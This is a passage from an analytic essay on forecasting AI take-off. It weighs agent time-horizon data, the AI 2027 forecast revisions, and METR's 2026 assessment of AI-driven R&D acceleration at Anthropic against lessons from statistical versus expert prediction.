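The success rate also varied by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He says the gap is growing because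 OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. If one treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a doubling scale, and draws METR's type of curve through both points, the horizons come out as follows:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
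| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, and growth at that level was slow. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it requires extending the curve far below the length of the shortest task. If agents had completed 25% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March instead of 23%, the 80% horizon would have appeared to fall from 20 minutes to 16. Naam's estimate should be more stable because he had data on shorter tasks. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* had also noticed slower growth at 80% on METR's own tasks, although METR considers the two trends very similar.

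The gap between benchmark and real-task horizons is less dramatic at 50% success. METR's benchmark horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's real-task horizon of 2.2 hours. The doubling times are also fairly close, at 3.6 months for the benchmark and five months for real tasks. At those rates, the ratio between the horizons would have grown about 1.5-fold in seven months. If the benchmark's 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio at 80% would have tripled over the same period. Naam is right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the success rate used.

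Much of a twelvefold gap was also predictable, because METR times people who are new to a project, while specialists inside a company may finish the same work up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. The change over time is harder to interpret because, as Infobae notes, OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate understates progress if they hand over messier jobs as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to pick jobs that suit agents.

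Agents can also be valuable despite frequent failures. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trade was hypothetical and the answers have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are useful only for 16-minute tasks.

A 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings. Real work would be 18 months behind the benchmark if task length doubled every 3.6 months, about two years behind if it doubled every five months, and eight years behind if it doubled every 19 months. The lag therefore depends heavily on the growth rate at high reliability, and estimates of that rate rest on less than a year of data. High reliability matters less for research that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as mathematics.

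### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI 2027 take-off forecast shows how much judgement can go into numerical results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that does the job of the best human researcher faster and in many copies. They got this figure by combining four possibilities:

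| Possibility | Probability | Time for human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher | 15% | None |
| It lacks skills that need new training environments | 25% | 2 years |
| Those environments also need much more computing | 30% | 5 years |
| The gap is a scientific problem, not an engineering one | 30% | 5 years |

Every probability and duration is a judgement. For the last case, the forecasters drew on the history of game-playing AI, which had overcome many similar obstacles in about a decade. In their simulation, they then assumed large speed-ups from AI, which shortened the total to 0.3 years. Four outside forecasters' estimates for the same stage averaged 0.55 years.

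The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep rather than all its human software engineers.

| Date | Forecast | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence in April 2028, if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Original forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
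| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a strong impression of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods using coding speed-ups and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's investigation inside Anthropic |

一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December dates are the new model's central values, and attributes much of the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo's forecast was earlier, around 2030. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, he said progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI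 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% when more data arrived.

The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), drew on both measurements and impressions. It adopted METR's new tasks and added recent models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement could not have come from a curve fitted to past scores, and in a plain exponential forecast it removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate.

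By August the group had lost confidence in using time horizons this way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the gain over working without AI keeps doubling. A speed-up of 2 is a gain of 1, so successive doublings produce speed-ups of 3, 5, 9 and 17. This method relies largely on self-reports instead of a benchmark. If staff report a speed-up of 4 but the true figure is 2.5, the gain is 1.5 instead of 3, and the forecast date moves one doubling time later.

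The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's investigation that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All six forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

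The expected length of take-off has changed as much as its starting date. The original forecast put superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder, and in the December forecast the gap was just over three years. In November the group thought AI might go from replacing the best researchers to outperforming top experts at virtually everything within a year.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Extending self-reported speed-ups gave the latest date. Keeping only the runs of their model in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November gave the earliest. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was slower than in a typical run that reached 1.7.

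Several of these methods start from the same recent acceleration at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The figure of 1.7 combines METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before with its guess that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.2.

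## METR's 2026 investigation inside Anthropic

The investigation that moved those forecasts gave outsiders an unusually close look at one company's progress, but most of the evidence is secret. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and talked to its researchers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

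### Eleven weeks with the company's records

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic provided. It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used in training, measures of how efficient the company's methods had become, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information that METR wanted.

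METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the best informed at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. The two researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but the people who helped it see much of the evidence already had views about that evidence.

The scores for unreleased models were especially useful because a trend based only on public releases would miss the most recent progress, and would seem to slow down if Anthropic began keeping its best models to itself. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put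 unreleased models on the same timeline as the rest. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

### How fast the scores rose

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, 12 months bring as much progress as almost 23 months used to. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani quote METR as equating the past year's gains with those made between October 2023 and October 2025.

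The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa explains. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because a point on an index has no natural size. Suppose models gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. Another scale might fit the same test results but place the hardest tasks closer together, which could shrink the second year's gain to 11 points and remove almost all of the acceleration. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of tests and left out certain models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version still gave a figure of around 2, so the lowest estimates are not typical.

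Adding models from all developers to the analysis reduced the acceleration to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have underestimated the earlier ones, which would exaggerate later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison with them would hide some of its progress.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
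|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |

According to Infobae, METR's main estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

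The last row is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including the evidence that Anthropic removed. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

METR had reasons to expect a lower number. It explains in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growing computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both. The investigators changed their minds, which suggests that they found the hidden evidence persuasive, but outsiders can't tell whether it justified the change.

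### Polls, interviews and documents

The most dramatic number in the investigation had little influence on METR's conclusion. In October, in informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and because an individual speed-up is not the same as a company-wide one. METR's 2025 trial gives another reason for doubt, because developers in it believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

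Taken literally, an individual speed-up of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, well above METR's central estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the opposite direction and asked how much faster researchers must be if progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

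1. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If methods had supplied half of earlier progress, for example, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speed-up must be the square of the number in the first step, or about 4 to 9.
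3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the required speed-up is about 10.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The match shows that the polls and the doubling could both be right, but it gives little support to either. Under Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of only 5.3 is enough to double progress, while Anthropic had earlier suggested about 40, so any poll result between those numbers would have matched some model.

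METR relied more on interviews and internal documents to learn how researchers were using AI. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another said the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. These accounts are easier to trust than a multiplier because researchers can remember skipping an experiment without imagining how last month would have gone without AI. But the accounts don't show how much faster the models improved, since ten quick experiments may all fail.

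Staff said that AI mainly helped people do research and rarely contributed on its own, though they saw early signs of more independent work in several parts of training. Rodriguez reports similar evidence from Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, still with people supervising.

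### Where the 80% comes from

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is a subjective guess, reached partly by ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think these could explain why it lasted.

The timing also gives some support to AI as the cause, since scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code by itself for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main one later. If so, the date when the acceleration began is weak evidence for what sustains it now. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest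 factor.

Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80%. According to Mowshowitz, it also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine why METR expects none to stop progress in the next year. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

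Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the details that would help a competitor most are also likely to be the ones a forecaster needs, such as how much each new method helped and how many experiments it took to find.

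### A jump, a slow start or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. (This is a different calculation from METR's 1.4 for all developers.) For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, with 5 of those points due to the larger run, the other 14 would be 1.4 times the old pace. The next year's gain should then also be 14 points, unless another such jump occurs.

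The newest models count somewhat against this. Mowshowitz says that from the public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. METR also thought they made a lasting change more plausible. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That is true, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection for anyone who has only the public evidence.

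A slow earlier period would also inflate the ratio. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, for instance because the company was behind its competitors and then caught up. If the normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that progress had sped up.

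Another weakness is that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, and says it is unsure how far the result extends to broader, less clearly defined work. But it also lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

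Anthropic's Model 2 may be a similar case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts it only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it a full set of general skills. If companies increasingly build models to do AI research, a general index could miss the abilities that matter most for take-off. The research test has problems too, since Mythos 5 did worse on it than the earlier Mythos Preview.

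### How much credit belongs to computing

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that once AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to devote more chips to testing them.

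Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which quadrupling labour alone makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing for experiments, progress speeds up by another factor of about 1.9, making it four times as fast overall. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and computing for 45%. If METR's 80% is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the total acceleration, computing for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

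The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in computing from the company's incentives instead of measuring it. The calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the same however many the company uses. That is probably false, since the company must either buy more chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article about the post, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One researcher METR interviewed does support the general picture, saying that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and computing were. METR's only public finding about computing for experiments is that it saw no sign of a serious shortage in the next 12 months, which would be true if Anthropic can assign more chips to experiments.

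Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic assigned more chips to experiments only because AI had made the experiments more useful, then they would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips without AI, and METR can reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting a take-off on a fixed supply of chips, because the company could not then add computing to match the extra labour.

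For each division, the table shows how much faster progress would be with AI than without it. For example, if the pace has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. The speed-up from AI would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Speed-up from AI if it causes 80% of the increase | If it causes 44% |
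|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 2× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 3× | 2.1× | 1.4× |

METR's uncertainty about the pace therefore allows a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.1, even if the 80% is correct. The calculation also assumes that the old pace would have continued without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's contribution is larger than the table shows.

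### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from growth in computing or other inputs. METR used a slightly different baseline, Anthropic's overall rate before October 2025. If the company had a faster stretch within that period, METR's 1.9 would be too high to compare with the threshold.

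In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR pointed out that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2", though the latter was accurate.

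METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

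McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also stressed METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

Early in November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers both observed and expected progress, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting METR's view of what its existing models had already done.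 The statement therefore supports METR's general picture but does not independently confirm the 1.9 or the 80%.

Anthropic had a large financial interest in how people understood the results, because it was preparing what could be the largest share offering in history. Investors may pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast as before. The findings also supported chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But crossing the threshold commits the company to stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development, which gave it a reason to stay below 2 in August. When it announced the crossing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

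METR is funded by donations, but it needs AI companies to let it in and uses the free model access they provide. That could make it reluctant to offend them, though in this case it publicly criticised Anthropic's August report and disclosed how much the company had removed.

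## How to weigh histories and interviews against trends

METR used judgement to combine test scores, company records and about 15 interviews into one estimate. A take-off forecaster must combine even more varied evidence. The table shows which question each of the eight kinds of evidence helps to answer: how fast progress has been, what caused it, or whether it will continue.

| Evidence | What people observed | Question it helps with | Main bias | Have later events tested it? |
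|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other technologies | Sudden jumps in 12 of 38 trends, slow adoption of electricity | Continuation | Researchers picked famous or promising cases | Not for AI |
| Researchers' estimates of past progress | Share of the distance to human level covered so far | Past speed | Respondents chose the finish line and the scale | Yes: extrapolated dates for language were decades too late |
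| Go and mathematics | Forecasts of specific results, then the results | Past speed | Few independent events, and companies chose what to attempt | Yes: AI won Olympiad gold in 2025, which forecasters had thought unlikely |
| Sources of gains in language models | Efficiency with and without each invention | Cause | Small experiments, extended to huge models | No |
| Interviews on automating research | Daily work, waits for chips, expectations | Cause and continuation | Volunteers already interested in the subject | Partly: engineering came first, but sooner than most expected |
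| Reported speed-ups | Beliefs about AI's help, and timed tasks | Cause | People misjudge how long work would have taken otherwise | Yes: developers who felt faster were slower |
| Trend forecasts | Task lengths and test scores | Past speed, and continuation if the rate holds | Tasks with checkable answers | Partly: the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal scores, records and interviews | Past speed and, less firmly, cause | One company, which removed much of the evidence | Not yet |

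Several of the forecasts that can now be checked were too slow, and they were made with different methods. Hanson's respondents gave impressions, the forecasters of MATH scores gave probabilities, and METR fitted a curve. But making every forecast faster would not be a safe correction, because progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

### Formulas against expert judgement

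In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. An expert can think the facts over, or a clerk can put them into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert.

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a method as the winner if it was better by a margin equivalent to 60% correct predictions against 50%. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The experts' experience and training made little difference. In the full report of this meta-analysis,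 *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois parolees would behave by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each one had. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

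A 1941 study of electroshock therapy is closer to the problem of using interviews. Wittman scored patients on 30 variables, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, and added up the scores with weights chosen by judgement. Across 343 patients, this scale predicted the outcome correctly about 81% of the time, against about 45% for the psychiatric staff who discussed each case at a conference. The staff's impressions were useful once they were combined by a fixed rule. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) likewise conclude from later reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision.

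The exact weights may matter less than having a rule. Grove and Meehl cite research in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights did remarkably well, although fitted weights did best in their own meta-analysis.

Averaging two forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel, but research on combining forecasts shows that it helps less when the errors are correlated. If both forecasts have the same typical error and the errors are independent, the average has 71% of that error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has 95% of it, so the second forecast adds little. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, cites a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler on the limits of information from dependent sources.

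### What carries over to take-off

Burgess knew the outcomes of thousands of parolees, but no take-off has happened yet, so nobody can fit a formula to past take-offs or check whether one works. Grove and Meehl advise clinics that doubt a formula developed elsewhere to use it anyway and count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A take-off forecaster can test a formula this way on next year's AI test scores, but not on take-off itself.

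A parole formula also works because the link between a prisoner's record and later behaviour changes slowly. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula should still work at a new clinic unless there is a positive reason to think the patients there are extremely different. Take-off forecasters have such a reason, because take-off would change the process that produces the data, with AI systems replacing the human researchers behind the past trend.

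Trends in AI also depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose the tasks, the starting year and the curve. Some of the data are estimates too. METR's January 2026 task set includes 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Meehl's evidence makes it doubtful that insiders can beat the trend by knowing things it leaves out. The clinicians usually had more information than the statistical formulas and still didn't predict better. The finding about combining evidence therefore carries over to take-off forecasts better than any particular trend does. A forecaster can collect facts from interviews and then follow a rule written beforehand for how far each kind of fact may move the forecast.

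### Keeping the trend until someone shows a mechanism

Such a rule needs a starting point, and the trend is the obvious candidate. Anyone can think of a reason why progress is about to speed up or stall, and a forecaster who adjusts for every such reason ends up relying on impressions. A fitted curve at least produces errors that other people can measure, as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of 53 technologies.

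Meehl allowed exceptions to following the formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has broken a leg. The injury is certain, its effect is obvious, and the formula could not have included it. Nuclear fission came close to this standard once physicists understood the chain reaction, because fission plainly made the old trend in explosives irrelevant.

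The software feedback loop meets only part of the standard. The mechanism is clear and AI already contributes to research, but estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the loop might speed progress up or fade. That is a good reason to give an accelerating curve substantial probability, but not to discard the steady one.

A forecaster who follows this policy should also check whether an apparent break in a trend comes only from combining series that grow at different rates. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 10 and grows 10-fold. Their total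 grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. An index of the best available models could accelerate in the same way when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

Repeated misses in the same direction would count against trusting the trend, and there has been at least one large miss. METR's seven-month doubling time, extended from a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, gives roughly 7 hours for November 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, though a forecaster who had noticed the arrival of reasoning models and switched to a steeper line would have done better. If forecasters who depart from the trend for stated reasons keep beating those who don't, the standard for a mechanism is too strict.

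### Starting from other technologies

Trends in AI are short, and most of the recent ones haven't ended. Histories of older technologies cover trends from start to finish, so the history of ships, unlike AI test scores, can show what happened after a trend became extraordinary. A forecaster could start with how often comparable trends broke, sped up or levelled off, and only then look at AI.

These frequencies are relevant even if AI is unique, though some people disagree. Grove and Meehl answer this kind of objection well. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and a doctor who replies that the patient is an individual and not a statistic. No sensible patient would accept that, because the success rate is still evidence about the risk.

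They concede that a harder problem remains. Each patient belongs to many groups, such as people of one age or people with one symptom, and the success rate differs between them. Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class. AI Impacts' technologies show how much the choice can matter:

| Reference class | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 trends | Sharp change in the rate of progress | 39% of trends |
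| All 38 trends | Robust jump of over a century | 32% of trends |
| 6 trends in product performance | Jump of over a century | 0% of trends |
| All 38 trends, averaged over time | Robust jump of over a century | About 1% per decade |

These frequencies don't contradict each other, because they are of different events over different periods. But a forecaster could use any of them as the base rate for "a break in AI progress", so the forecast could start anywhere from 0% to 39%.

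The policy would lose most of its appeal if equally reasonable classes kept giving such different answers to the same precise question. It would also fail if AI has a feature that directly affects the rate of progress and that no member of the class shares. AI's ability to do AI research may be such a feature. Electric motors, for example, helped to build better motors but did not design them. Histories are therefore more useful for deciding how wide a forecast should be than where its centre should be. They give good reason to allow for both a large change of pace and an early end.

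### Giving insiders extra weight

People at AI companies use new models months before the public does. At Anthropic, this early access mattered because the scores of unreleased models counted against the view that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez reports that METR's findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. Mowshowitz complains that insiders had been saying much the same thing for some time and that outsiders should have listened.

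This is the best argument for trusting insiders, but it supports trusting their data more than their opinions. METR changed its view largely because of internal evidence that it analysed itself, not because of the staff polls. The company's public statements are also a poor substitute for its data, since its August report left out the private version's central estimate of just under 2.

Comparing insiders' dated forecasts with public trends could show how much extra weight insiders deserve. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts of how a future model would score. If METR or Anthropic published them after the model's release, next to what a curve through the public scores would have predicted on the same date, anyone could see which was closer to the actual score. One comparison would prove little, but if insiders did no better than the curve over a dozen models, their early access would be a reason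 to ask them for data, not to give their forecasts extra weight.

### Pooling a measurement with interviews

Grove and Meehl object to "using both" a formula and human judgment, because a dental school that gets a yes from its formula and a no from its committee still has to admit or reject the applicant. A forecaster who states a range can combine the two estimates by a fixed rule, which makes the combination a formula too. A common rule is to weight each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. Because speed-ups multiply, the calculation uses logarithms, so that doubling and halving count as equally large changes.

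Take METR's main result, that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The natural logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64. The interval is 0.62 wide in logarithms, and a 95% interval normally spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.16. (The interval is not quite symmetrical around 1.9, but using its midpoint of 2.05 would change little.)

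Suppose, for illustration, that an interviewee puts the progress speed-up at 2.5, with a standard error of 0.7 in logarithms. This gives a 95% range from 0.6, which would be a slowdown, to almost 10. The 2.5 has to be a progress speed-up over the same earlier period as the 1.9. An individual speed-up, such as the staff's 12, would need converting first.

The measurement gets a weight of 1 / 0.16², or about 39, and the interview gets 1 / 0.7², or about 2. The interview therefore supplies 5% of the total:

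pooled logarithm = 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.92 ≈ 0.65

This corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.9, so the interview has hardly moved the estimate. Equal weights would have given 2.2.

The standard error of 0.16 is probably too small, because it leaves out uncertainty about the scale and the choice of tasks. METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. If we treat that as an 80% range, which is another assumption, the standard error rises to 0.33, the interview's share rises to 18%, and the pooled estimate becomes 2.0.

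A larger set of interviews could deserve more weight. If 15 people are interviewed and their answers average 2.5, each with an error of 0.7, the formula given earlier for independent opinions produces the results in the table for three assumed correlations between their errors.

| Interviews | Interviews' share, trend error 0.16 | Pooled speed-up | Interviews' share, trend error 0.33 | Pooled speed-up |
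|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 1.9× | 18% | 2.0× |
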